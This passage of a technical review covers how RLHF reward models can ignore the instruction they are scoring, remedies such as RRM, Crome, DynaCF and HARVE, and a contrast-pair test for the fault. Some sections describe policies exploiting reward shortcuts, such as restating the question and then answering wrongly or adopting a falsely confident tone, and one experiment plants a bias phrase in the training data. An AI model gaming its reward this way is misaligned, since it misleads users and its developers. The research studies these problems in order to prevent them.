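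ConvexDA makes the reward model rely less on particular words in the response, and RewardFusion evens out erratic scores, but neither method teaches the model that a different instruction needs a different answer. Together they raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings from 0.46 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.36 to 0.42 on another. On the three smaller base models, the two methods together gained only 1.4 to 2.2 points on either measure of consistency.

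The exact gain from ConvexDA is slightly uncertain. The main results give it 56.5% response consistency for LLaMA-7B, but an appendix table on model size gives 55.6%, with scores on all four datasets identical to RewardFusion's. This looks like a copying error. A separate chart agrees with the main results, showing 59.9% for ConvexDA on the translation data rather than the appendix table's 58.4%. A third table repeats the lower figures for a version that rephrased responses with the language model T5, so the error may have spread, or both this table and the appendix table may describe a different version. Either way, the gain is two to three points.

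### Borrowing wrong answers from other prompts

Any preference dataset can supply mismatched responses without a search for similar instructions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, take responses from randomly chosen prompts and train the reward model to reject them. (RRM stands for robust reward model. It has no connection with RRM-32B, the reasoning model tested on *IF-RewardBench*.)

The argument starts from two possible causes of a preference: how well a response serves the prompt, and features such as length or bold type that don't depend on the prompt. If better responses also tend to be longer, ordinary pairs can't always show whether length itself matters. When the two always occur together, many reward models fit the data equally well. Responses from other prompts help separate them, because they can be long and polished without serving the prompt at all.

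The recipe works as follows:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own two responses with each of the four borrowed ones, and label the prompt's own response as better. This gives eight new examples.
3. Pair the borrowed responses with one another and label each pair a tie, since none of them answers the prompt. This gives six more.

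The prompt's own rejected response also beats the borrowed ones, on the assumption that it is at least an acceptable answer.

Suppose $y$ is a response to prompt $x$ and $y'$ is a borrowed one. The loss that this comparison adds is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\big[g(y)-g(y')\big]+\big[m(x,y)-m(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

A reward model that ignores the prompt has only the first bracket to work with. But every response in this recipe wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, so the first bracket averages zero over the whole dataset. Since $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, its average can't be lower than its value at the average:

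$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)\big]\;\ge\;-\log\sigma(0)=\log2\approx0.69.$$

This is the loss for guessing, and no preference for length or style can improve on it. The matching part can lower the loss to 0.13 if it gives each prompt's own response a two-point lead and the prompt-free parts are equal. On ordinary pairs, by contrast, the invented reward model that used only length reached a loss of 0.56.

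Training on the ties shrinks the prompt-free difference in score between responses. For two borrowed responses whose scores differ by $d$, the loss is $-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big]$, which is lowest at $d=0$. Neither response fits the prompt, so $d$ consists mostly of the prompt-free difference.

### What RRM achieved

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The recipe would have produced about 9.8 million extra examples, most of them too easy to be useful. They first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new examples. They kept an example only if the predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, counting a tie as 0.5. Together with the original pairs, this left 2.4 million examples, more than three times as many as in standard training. Filtering upsets the exact balance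 of wins and losses, but it does so by selecting examples where the first model's preferences made its predictions inaccurate.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. This category includes polished answers to the wrong question. Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, possibly because the ties suppress useful signals that don't depend on the prompt, such as whether the steps of a calculation fit together. But the loss didn't appear in most later comparisons that used other training data, so it may depend on the dataset.

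The policies improved too. With DPO training, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the correction, it rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a weaker preference for length. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from the rest of the reward, did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench (8.39) but worse on AlpacaEval 2 (48.3% after correction). Removing the ties hardly changed either result, so most of the improvement must have come from the mismatched responses.

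In another experiment, Liu and colleagues planted a bias by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to a policy's responses. In best-of-$n$ selection, RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the standard reward model did.

Their reward model reads both responses at once and predicts the winner, an easier task than a scalar reward model's. Later work applied the method to scalar models and also found large gains on Chat Hard. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) likewise reports that borrowing responses from other prompts works.

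### Why random mismatches teach little about small differences

The Bradley–Terry loss has the largest gradient on comparisons that the reward model gets wrong or scores nearly equal. In the invented example, an exact answer scores 4 points higher than an unrelated one and 0.3 points higher than a good answer to a very similar instruction. The gradient with respect to the score difference $d$ has magnitude $1-\sigma(d)$, which is 0.018 for the unrelated answer and 0.43 for the similar one, about 24 times as large. Once the reward model can recognise an answer about the wrong subject, training on more random mismatches improves it very little.

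The mismatch tests showed that most reward models can already do this without special training. RRM's filter helps by discarding the easiest mismatches, but it can't add hard ones that the shuffle didn't produce. In a large, varied dataset, a random draw will rarely pair a question about RAM with the answer to one about ROM.

The method could be improved by borrowing responses from the most similar prompts instead of random ones, which amounts to training on contrast pairs. This makes wrong labels more likely, because a response to a very similar prompt may also answer the original well. For future work, Liu and colleagues suggest matching the borrowed response to the prompt's own response in features such as length, so that a reward model would have fewer cues besides the content.

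### Changing one quality at a time

A language model can write near misses directly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome comes closest to a contrast pair when the rewrite makes an answer less relevant, although the instruction stays the same.

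A rewrite can also change features that shouldn't matter. Making an answer clearer may make it longer, for example. Crome therefore pairs the two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, as RRM does with borrowed responses. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(d)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

where $d$ is the difference in score and $\lambda$, which Srivastava and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the ties.

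They compared scalar reward models trained on the same preference data with the standard method, RRM and Crome. The table gives accuracy on Chat Hard followed by the RewardBench average, in percent:

| Base model | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 58.9 / 79.1 | 69.2 / 83.5 | 65.8 / 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 46.3 / 72.7 | 59.7 / 78.2 | 58.7 / 80.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 38.3 / 65.5 | 49.3 / 67.0 | 53.6 / 72.5 |

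Crome had the highest average each time, mainly because it did much better on safety. But RRM scored higher on Chat Hard for the two larger models, and in three of six comparisons when the pairwise rankers the team also trained are included. Random mismatches may therefore be at least as useful as careful rewrites when the wrong response is a tempting answer to another question.

Crome also kept more of its accuracy on reworded inputs. When each model chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied.

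Crome depends on a language model that can identify the right qualities and rewrite answers reliably. Writing and checking several new answers per question also adds work. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Gemma 3, a smaller open model, Crome still beat RRM on average (85.2% against 82.5%) but scored lower on Chat Hard (68.8% against 72.0%).

### Choosing which pairs to learn from

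A developer can also keep the same data and change how much the reward model learns from each pair. Mao and colleagues prioritise pairs in which the prompt-free part of the reward does not already favour the preferred response.

Suppose the preferred response in a pair leads by 0.5 points, made up of a prompt-free lead of 2 and a matching part of $-1.5$. The standard loss still exerts a push of 0.38 on this pair. In response, training could increase the prompt-free lead further, which would strengthen the shortcut. If the prompt-free lead were $-2$, increasing it would reduce a mistaken preference, and increasing the matching part would also help.

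For each batch, Mao and colleagues calculate the prompt-free leads and split the pairs into those with small leads and those with large leads. They train on the small-lead pairs and return the others to the dataset, where they can be drawn again a limited number of times. The boundary between the groups moves gradually as the reward model changes. The method needs no second model, but it has to score each pair under several prompts to estimate the lead.

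With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for RRM on the same data. The Chat Hard score rose from 50% to 59%, compared with 56% for RRM. Policies also improved after DPO, but with a smaller lead over RRM. Their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.6%, compared with 39.5% for RRM and 30.5% for standard training.

Mao and colleagues also tried the method on their training set with reversed labels and added requests about length, a set that resembles contrast pairs. The RewardBench average rose from 46.4% to 51.6%, almost the level reached without the added examples. But they explain that the method favoured the original pairs, which were harder to learn. This limited the damage from the added examples, but the RewardBench scores don't show whether the reward model learned to follow the requests about length.

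Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use a different signal to reduce the weight of suspicious pairs. Before training, simple rules produce versions of the preferred response with different formatting, wording or tone but the same content. During training, the method checks how these changes affect the response's lead over the rejected one. If $d_i$ is the original lead and $d_{i,k}$ the lead of version $k$, the sensitivity of pair $i$ is

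$$s_i=\frac1{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}|d_i-d_{i,k}|+\mu\,\frac1{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\mathbf{1}[d_{i,k}<0],$$

where $K_i$ is the number of versions and $\mu$ an extra penalty when the change reverses the ranking. The pair's weight in the loss is $\max(0.1,\,1-s_i)$. If reformatting cuts a lead from 0.8 to 0.3, the pair keeps half its weight.

On the hard section of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Gains on RewardBench 2 were smaller, at 2.6 and 0.1 points. The weights have to be updated as the reward model learns. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the 69.0% of standard training.

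DynaCF never changes the instruction. A reward model that ignored the instruction but judged the content of responses consistently would have low sensitivity, so its training pairs would keep almost their full weight. The method can weaken some shortcuts, but it doesn't directly detect the fault that contrast pairs expose.

### Changing the model itself

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add a second network that uses the response to predict an embedding of the prompt's intent. If the prediction is far from the real embedding, the response probably doesn't address the prompt. They use the size of this error to guide the reward model's training.

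The extra network takes less than an hour to train on one consumer graphics card. It could not distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, scoring near 50% however much data it had. This is reasonable, since both responses usually address the same prompt, but it means the signal measures relevance rather than quality.

Whether this signal would help with contrast pairs depends on the embedding. Suppose the network recovers prompts perfectly and each embedding has length 1. The squared distance between two prompts is then $2(1-\cos)$, which is 2 for a cosine similarity of 0 and 0.2 for a similarity of 0.9. At a similarity of 0.9, an answer about ROM to a question about RAM would produce a tenth of the error that an unrelated answer does, and ordinary prediction errors could easily hide so small an error.

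*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. The other part is meant to hold features such as length and flattery. A second output layer is trained to predict the reward from that part, while the representation is trained to make the prediction fail. This should leave the useful information in the part that determines the score. The method improved results on mathematical and dialogue tasks. However, if the representation barely distinguishes two similar instructions, dividing it won't restore the difference.

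*HARVE* (2026) edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The last layer calculates the score as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ represents the instruction and response together. From a small set of good responses and matched versions that exploit a known weakness, the method identifies directions in $h$ associated with the exploits. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the edited weights are

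$$w'=w-UU^{\top}w.$$

After the edit, movement along those directions no longer changes the score. In tests on eight reward models, using 1,203 matched pairs that covered 13 kinds of exploit, the edit made the models more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved their general performance.

This edit is the easiest remedy for a developer who already has a reward model, but it can only remove sensitivity. If the original weights aren't sensitive to the difference between two instructions, removing competing influences may make that difference matter relatively more, but it can't make the model detect it. The edit could also remove useful information that lies along the same directions.

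### Putting every prompt on the same scale

Another group of methods makes scores comparable between prompts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained WildReward on signs of user satisfaction in real conversations. They used ordinal regression, which predicts ordered levels such as "dissatisfied" and "satisfied". In its usual form, the probability of reaching level $k$ is

$$P(\text{level}\ge k\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-\tau_k\big),$$

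with the same thresholds $\tau_k$ for every prompt. Adding an offset to all scores under one prompt changes these probabilities, so the loss determines the offset, as it does when a reward model learns from ratings.

A common scale could improve instruction consistency and help select data across prompts. In a matched experiment on HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. The model trained on ratings selected responses that people had rated 0.18 points more helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4. But the two researchers found no clear advantage for the 8-billion-parameter WildReward. The responses it selected from HelpSteer had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models.

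For RLHF, the offset is the wrong thing to fix. Satisfaction levels could still help, as ratings may, by showing how much worse one answer is than another.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A general language model can work through what the instruction asks and check the response against it before giving a verdict. The evidence that this helps with similar instructions is stronger than for most other remedies, because GPT-4 succeeded on the original contrast pairs and GLM-4.6 scored lower on *IF-RewardBench* without its reasoning. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since RRM-32B also reasons and scored low on that benchmark.

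The main objection is cost. To get usable scores from two Claude models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked for ten separate ratings of each response, which took 55,536 requests per model. They limited each reply to eight tokens, so the judges didn't write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning may require scores for hundreds of thousands of responses, and written reasoning would make each score more expensive. Even after averaging ten ratings, the two judges tied on 27% and 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, and tied scores can't train the policy to favor one response over the other.

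To use a judge less often, a developer could have it label difficult comparisons and train a scalar reward model on those labels. Crome similarly uses a language model to write its training examples.

### How close were the tests to contrast pairs?

Of these remedies, only contrast-pair training, ConvexDA, RewardFusion and GPT-4 as a judge have published scores on the original contrast pairs. The closest test for RRM, Crome, and the method from Mao and colleagues is Chat Hard. The closest for DynaCF is the hard section of RM-Bench, which varies the response and its style but not the instruction.

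A reward model can score better on these tests without making better use of the instruction. In many Chat Hard items, the wrong response is deliberately more polished than the right one. Suppose the right response gains 0.3 points for matching the instruction and the wrong one gains 0.5 for its polish. Cutting the bonus for polish to 0.2 makes the ranking correct, but the match still adds only 0.3. On ordinary contrast pairs, either response may be more polished, so the same change would help less. RRM's 14-point gain on Chat Hard may therefore overstate how much it would gain on questions like the one about RAM.

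### When removing one bias strengthens another

Many of these methods risk redirecting optimisation towards other biases when they correct one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this *reward bias substitution*.

This can happen while the reward model is learning. In the earlier example, once the reward model had learned to use length, the push to learn other features fell to 75% of its original strength. A remedy that prevents the model from using length restores the full push. That encourages it to learn the match between instruction and response, but also any other shortcut that predicts the labels, such as a confident tone.

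Removing one bias from the reward can also strengthen another while the policy is training. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of true quality, a bonus for length and a bonus for confident tone, and that all three vary independently and by the same amount. For a fixed KL divergence $K$ from the starting policy, the policy that maximizes this reward moves $\sqrt{2K/3}$ standard deviations along each. If a developer removes the length bonus, it moves $\sqrt{2K/2}$ along the remaining two, or 22% further. Quality improves, but its tone also becomes more confident. If false confidence does more harm than extra length did, users could end up worse off. With a fixed KL penalty $\beta$ instead of a fixed divergence, the movement along tone would stay the same, so part of the effect depends on how the developer decides when to stop training.

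Training on mismatched responses is less prone to this problem, because no feature of the response alone can reliably identify the right one. But the reward model can still learn shortcuts that depend on the prompt. A response that fits its instruction usually repeats some of the instruction's words, so the model could learn to count shared words instead of checking the answer. In the printed RealSumm example, matching the names would be enough to pick the right response. A policy trained against such a reward could learn to restate the question before answering it wrongly. To rule this out, some of the wrong responses in training need to repeat the instruction's words, as "RAM stands for Read-Only Memory" does.

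## How should a reward model be tested for this fault before it is used?

A team can test a reward model by building contrast pairs from the instructions it plans to train on and scoring all four combinations of instruction and response in each pair. One particular sum of the four scores depends only on the matching part of the reward, so it shows whether the reward model uses the difference between the instructions at all. Comparing the two responses under each instruction then shows whether it uses that difference enough. The procedure below combines steps from several studies, but nobody appears to have checked whether reward models that pass all of it train better policies.

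### Building the pairs

The test instructions should come from the planned RLHF training set, because test results carry over less well to other kinds of prompt. They should not also appear in the reward model's own training data. This overlap is easy to miss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 94 of the 511 opening messages in their test set were in the preference data for the older Skywork model.

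If the training set has multi-turn conversations, the test should keep the whole conversation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the last user message, the score of the final response changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average. Some contrast pairs can therefore differ only in an earlier message, such as one that sets a word limit.

An embedding search will find similar instructions, but an upper limit on similarity, like the one Shen and colleagues used, may remove pairs that differ by one word. A team can write those pairs itself by changing a number, a name or a requirement. Some edits should only rearrange the words. "Convert 50 miles to kilometres" and "Convert 50 kilometres to miles" contain the same words, so a reward model that only counts the words an instruction and response share can't tell which answer belongs to which instruction.

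*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built on this principle to test models that match images to captions. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption might describe a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree.

The responses should come from the policy the team is about to train, since the reward model will score that policy's responses. The team can sample several responses to both instructions and choose one for each, so that the two are close in length and style.

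People or a strong language model should then judge each of the four combinations separately, answering yes or no to "Does this response follow this instruction?" The team keeps a pair only if both matched combinations get a yes and both mismatched ones get a no. A forced choice between two combinations, like the one Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4, would produce an answer even if a response suited both instructions.

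For Winoground, at least ten crowd workers judged each combination of image and caption on its own. In one example, all ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images, although the experts who wrote the example thought it fitted one better. A team testing a reward model should drop pairs like this. If a tenth of the pairs had no right answer, even a perfect reward model would average only 95%, because it could only guess on those pairs.

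### A sum that isolates the match

As before, the score is $r(x,y)=c(x)+g(y)+m(x,y)$, where $c$ is a prompt offset, $g$ is a prompt-free part and $m$ is a matching part. The test should use a weighted sum of the four scores in which $c$ and $g$ cancel.

An offset under $x_A$ adds the same amount to $r(x_A,y_A)$ and $r(x_A,y_B)$, so these two scores need opposite weights. A prompt-free bonus for $y_A$ adds the same amount to $r(x_A,y_A)$ and $r(x_B,y_A)$, so these need opposite weights too. The same argument applies to $x_B$ and $y_B$. Apart from its scale, only one sum meets all these conditions:

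$$T=r(x_A,y_A)+r(x_B,y_B)-r(x_A,y_B)-r(x_B,y_A).$$

Substituting the three parts leaves

$$T=m(x_A,y_A)+m(x_B,y_B)-m(x_A,y_B)-m(x_B,y_A).$$

For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the four-score statistic is the change in the log-odds of preferring $y_A$ to $y_B$ when the instruction changes from $x_B$ to $x_A$.

Suppose the RAM question has an offset of 1.0 and the ROM question one of 0.2. Suppose the prompt-free parts are 0.4 for "Random Access Memory" and 0.9 for "Read-Only Memory", and a correct match adds 0.3. The scores are then:

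| | "Random Access Memory." | "Read-Only Memory." |
|---|---|---|
| RAM question | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ROM question | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The matched scores add up to 3.1 and the mismatched scores to 2.5, so $T=0.6$. $T$ is twice the value of a correct match and does not depend on the offsets or the prompt-free parts. Changing the question multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by $e^{0.6}\approx1.8$.

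But the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher on the RAM question. The right answer leads by $-0.2$ there and by $0.8$ on the ROM question. Calling these leads $d_A$ and $d_B$, we have $T=d_A+d_B$, and both are positive only if

$$\frac{T}{2}>\frac{|d_A-d_B|}{2}.$$

In this example, the left side (the value of a match) is 0.3, and the right side (the prompt-free advantage of "Read-Only Memory") is 0.5. A reward model answers both questions correctly only when the left side is larger.

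A team should therefore report $T$ and the share of pairs in which both leads are positive. That share is always zero for a reward model that ignores the instruction.

### Comparison with Winoground's scores

Thrush and colleagues give a model two images and their two captions. To pass the text score, the model must choose the right caption for both images, and to pass the image score, it must choose the right image for both captions. The group score requires all four choices to be correct. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) explains that a model scoring at random passes the text score a quarter of the time, the image score a quarter of the time, and the group score a sixth of the time. The group rate is a sixth because both matched image-caption pairs must score higher than both mismatched pairs, and the two matched pairs are only one of the six combinations that could rank in the top two.

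Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a looser measure. For two images and two captions, it counts an example as correct if the scores of the matched pairs have a larger sum than those of the mismatched pairs, which is the same as $T>0$. Random scores pass this test half the time.

The same model can score very differently on different measures. The next table shows what three invented reward models would score, in percent. The third adds 0.3 points for a match, as in the example above. Its offsets and prompt-free parts each have a standard deviation of 1, and the matching part of each score has random variation of 0.2.

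| Invented reward model | Response consistency | Both questions right | Group score | $T>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction, apart from tiny random variation | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gives random scores | 50 | 25 | 17 | 50 |
| Uses the instruction weakly | 58 | 17 | 4 | 93 |

The reward model that uses the instruction weakly does worse than random scoring on the two strict measures, because its strong preferences outweigh the instruction's effect on its scores. Only the last column clearly distinguishes it from a reward model that ignores the instruction.

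Real image models have shown a similar pattern. All the models that Thrush and colleagues tested had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%, while people scored 85.5%. Most of the models scored 0% on examples where both images came from the same photo series. Thrush and colleagues attribute this to the models always choosing the same image regardless of the caption, or the same caption regardless of the image. Zhu and colleagues found that SigLIP-B16, a newer image model, had a group score of 10% but passed the looser test on 67% of examples. GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 91%. Part of each increase comes from the looser test's higher chance level, but SigLIP-B16 also moved from below chance to above it.

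Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score underestimates what models can do. They can turn the looser result into correct separate choices by training the model further on its own best pairing for each example. This works because they know each image belongs to exactly one caption. RLHF has no such pairing, because the policy's responses all answer the same instruction. The looser measure is therefore better for diagnosing a reward model, but the share with both questions right is closer to how the reward model is used in training.

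### How many pairs?

The number of pairs depends on how small a difference the team needs to detect. To distinguish a true score of $p$ from 50% at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, a test needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent pairs. For a score of 53.6%, the 2023 average for response consistency, this is about 1,500. For 55% it is about 780, and for 60% about 190. With half of the 1,500, a reward model whose true score was 53.6% would reach significance only about half the time.

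The four-score statistic can need far fewer pairs than response consistency because it removes most of the unrelated variation. Detecting that the third invented reward model uses the instruction would take about 290 pairs with response consistency, but nine with the sign of $T$. But nine pairs are too few to represent a training set, and the reduction is smaller if the match itself varies more from pair to pair.

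The human comparison also needs enough items. If people get 82% right, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way with 100 items and about 2 points with 1,500.

These calculations assume independent pairs. If one instruction appears in several pairs, its quirks affect all of them. With $k$ pairs per instruction and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $N$ pairs are equivalent to about $N/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, 1,500 pairs built from 300 instructions, with five pairs each and a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 680 independent pairs. The margins of error should come from resampling whole instructions with all their pairs.

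To compare two reward models, the team should test both on the same pairs and look at the pairs that only one model gets right. If the models differ on 20% of pairs and one is 5 points better overall, about 630 pairs are enough to detect that difference. If each model were tested on a separate set and scored near 60%, each set would need about 1,500 pairs.

### Controls

A positive $T$ shows that the score depends on the combination of instruction and response, but it doesn't show that the reward model has understood either. As a first check, the team can replace the reward model with a count of the words that the instruction and response share. If this count also gives a positive $T$ for most pairs, the test is too easy and needs more pairs with rearranged words, or wrong responses that repeat the instruction's words.

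To measure how much $T$ varies when it should be zero, the team replaces $x_B$ with a paraphrase of $x_A$, keeps the same two responses and recalculates $T$. Both instructions now ask for the same thing, so any nonzero value comes from the wording. If values of this size are common among the real contrast pairs, the reward model doesn't reliably distinguish a change of task from a change of phrasing.

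The paraphrases need checking too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rejected any variant that repeated the original prompt or had fewer than five words, and gave the language model one more attempt. 50 of their 519 prompts still had no valid paraphrase. These had a median length of 113 words, compared with 40 for the rest, and half were from multi-turn conversations. Dropping such prompts makes the test less like the training data, so the team should report how many it dropped.

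The team can roughly estimate the prompt-free preference by scoring both responses under a generic instruction such as "Please respond." If the scores differ by more than $T/2$, that preference probably explains the wrong answers. The estimate is rough because such a vague instruction is unusual, and the reward model may react to it unexpectedly.

The team should also try wrong prompts at several distances from the original: random prompts, related tasks, close neighbours and single-word edits. The results show how similar two instructions can be before the reward model confuses them. The team can control for prompt length at the same time. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose random wrong prompts within 10% of the original's word count, scores fell by almost exactly as much as with unrestricted random prompts, so differences in prompt length did not cause the fall. Any test that compares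 scores across prompts can use a fixed stock reply to reveal offsets, though the four-score statistic doesn't need this control.

### Checking the input template

The mismatch tests showed that leaving out the end marker can make a working reward model look faulty. This marker is a special token at the end of a text, and many reward models calculate the score from the last token. If the marker is missing, the score comes from a position that the model never learned to use.

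Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that removing the marker made scores fall less under random wrong prompts. In four of the five main reward models that use it, the fall shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. It went from 3.6 to 0.7 for ArmoRM, but only from 3.6 to 2.2 for the older Skywork model. Tulu 3's fall was small to begin with, and went from 1.1 to 0.5. DPA's results didn't change because it uses a fixed text format without the marker. Removing the start marker had little effect on any of the models.

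A response that is too long can cause the same problem, because cutting off the end of the input also removes the marker. The size of the fall also depends on which output is tested. ArmoRM's helpfulness score fell by 3.6 standard deviations, while its score combining several qualities fell by 2.3.

Before running the contrast test, the team should try to reproduce a published benchmark score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for seven models and came within one point in all twelve comparisons that used the main scoring method. The team should also run a few examples through both the test code and the code that will train the policy, and check that the scores agree. Otherwise, a reward model could pass the test and then receive badly formatted input throughout training.

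### Reading the results

The next table gives the likely consequences of four patterns on close neighbours. "Across instructions" means comparing one response's scores under the two instructions.

| Result | Training a policy | Choosing among samples | Filtering data across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ near zero | No push towards the right answer; other preferences decide | Picks the response it prefers in general | May keep answers to the wrong question |
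| $T$ positive, but one question wrong | Pushes towards the wrong answer on that question | Picks the wrong answer if both are among the samples | May still keep wrong answers |
| Both questions right, but wrong across instructions | Right direction; the offset cancels | Right choice | The offset may help or harm |
| All comparisons right | Right direction, if the leads are large enough | Right choice | Still needs a direct test |

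The entries for choosing among samples follow from the definition of that method, which keeps the sample with the highest score. They apply only when the samples contain both the right and the wrong answer. If the policy almost never writes the wrong answer, a failed pair does little harm, so the team should also record how often the policy makes each kind of mistake.

The entries for policy training are partly inference. The optimal policy under a KL penalty depends only on the size and direction of score differences between answers to the same instruction. In the example, the right answer on the RAM question trailed by 0.2 points, the same gap that cut correct answers from 90% to 55% in the earlier calculation. But real training may stop far from the optimum, and what the policy learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. Nobody has tested whether $T$, or the share of pairs with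 both questions right, predicts the quality of the trained policy.

The first two patterns also suggest different remedies, though this is another inference. If $T$ is near zero, weakening a preference for length won't help the reward model choose the right answer. The model needs training examples in which the right answer depends on the instruction. If $T$ is positive but the reward model often gets one question wrong, reducing its prompt-free preferences may be enough.

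Contrast pairs are least informative when the reward model will be used to filter responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine scorers by the quality of the responses they selected from HelpSteer. Neither the scorer whose scores fell most when responses were paired with the wrong prompts nor the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected the best responses. Their selections were 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best on a scale from 0 to 4.

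A team that plans to filter data should therefore have people rate a sample of responses to many prompts, have each candidate reward model select its top share, and compare the average ratings of the selected responses. Choosing a reward model this way instead of by within-prompt accuracy improved the selection by 0.04 points on held-out prompts. That gain disappeared when the two researchers left out 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts can't contribute to within-prompt accuracy, but a filter must still keep or reject their responses.
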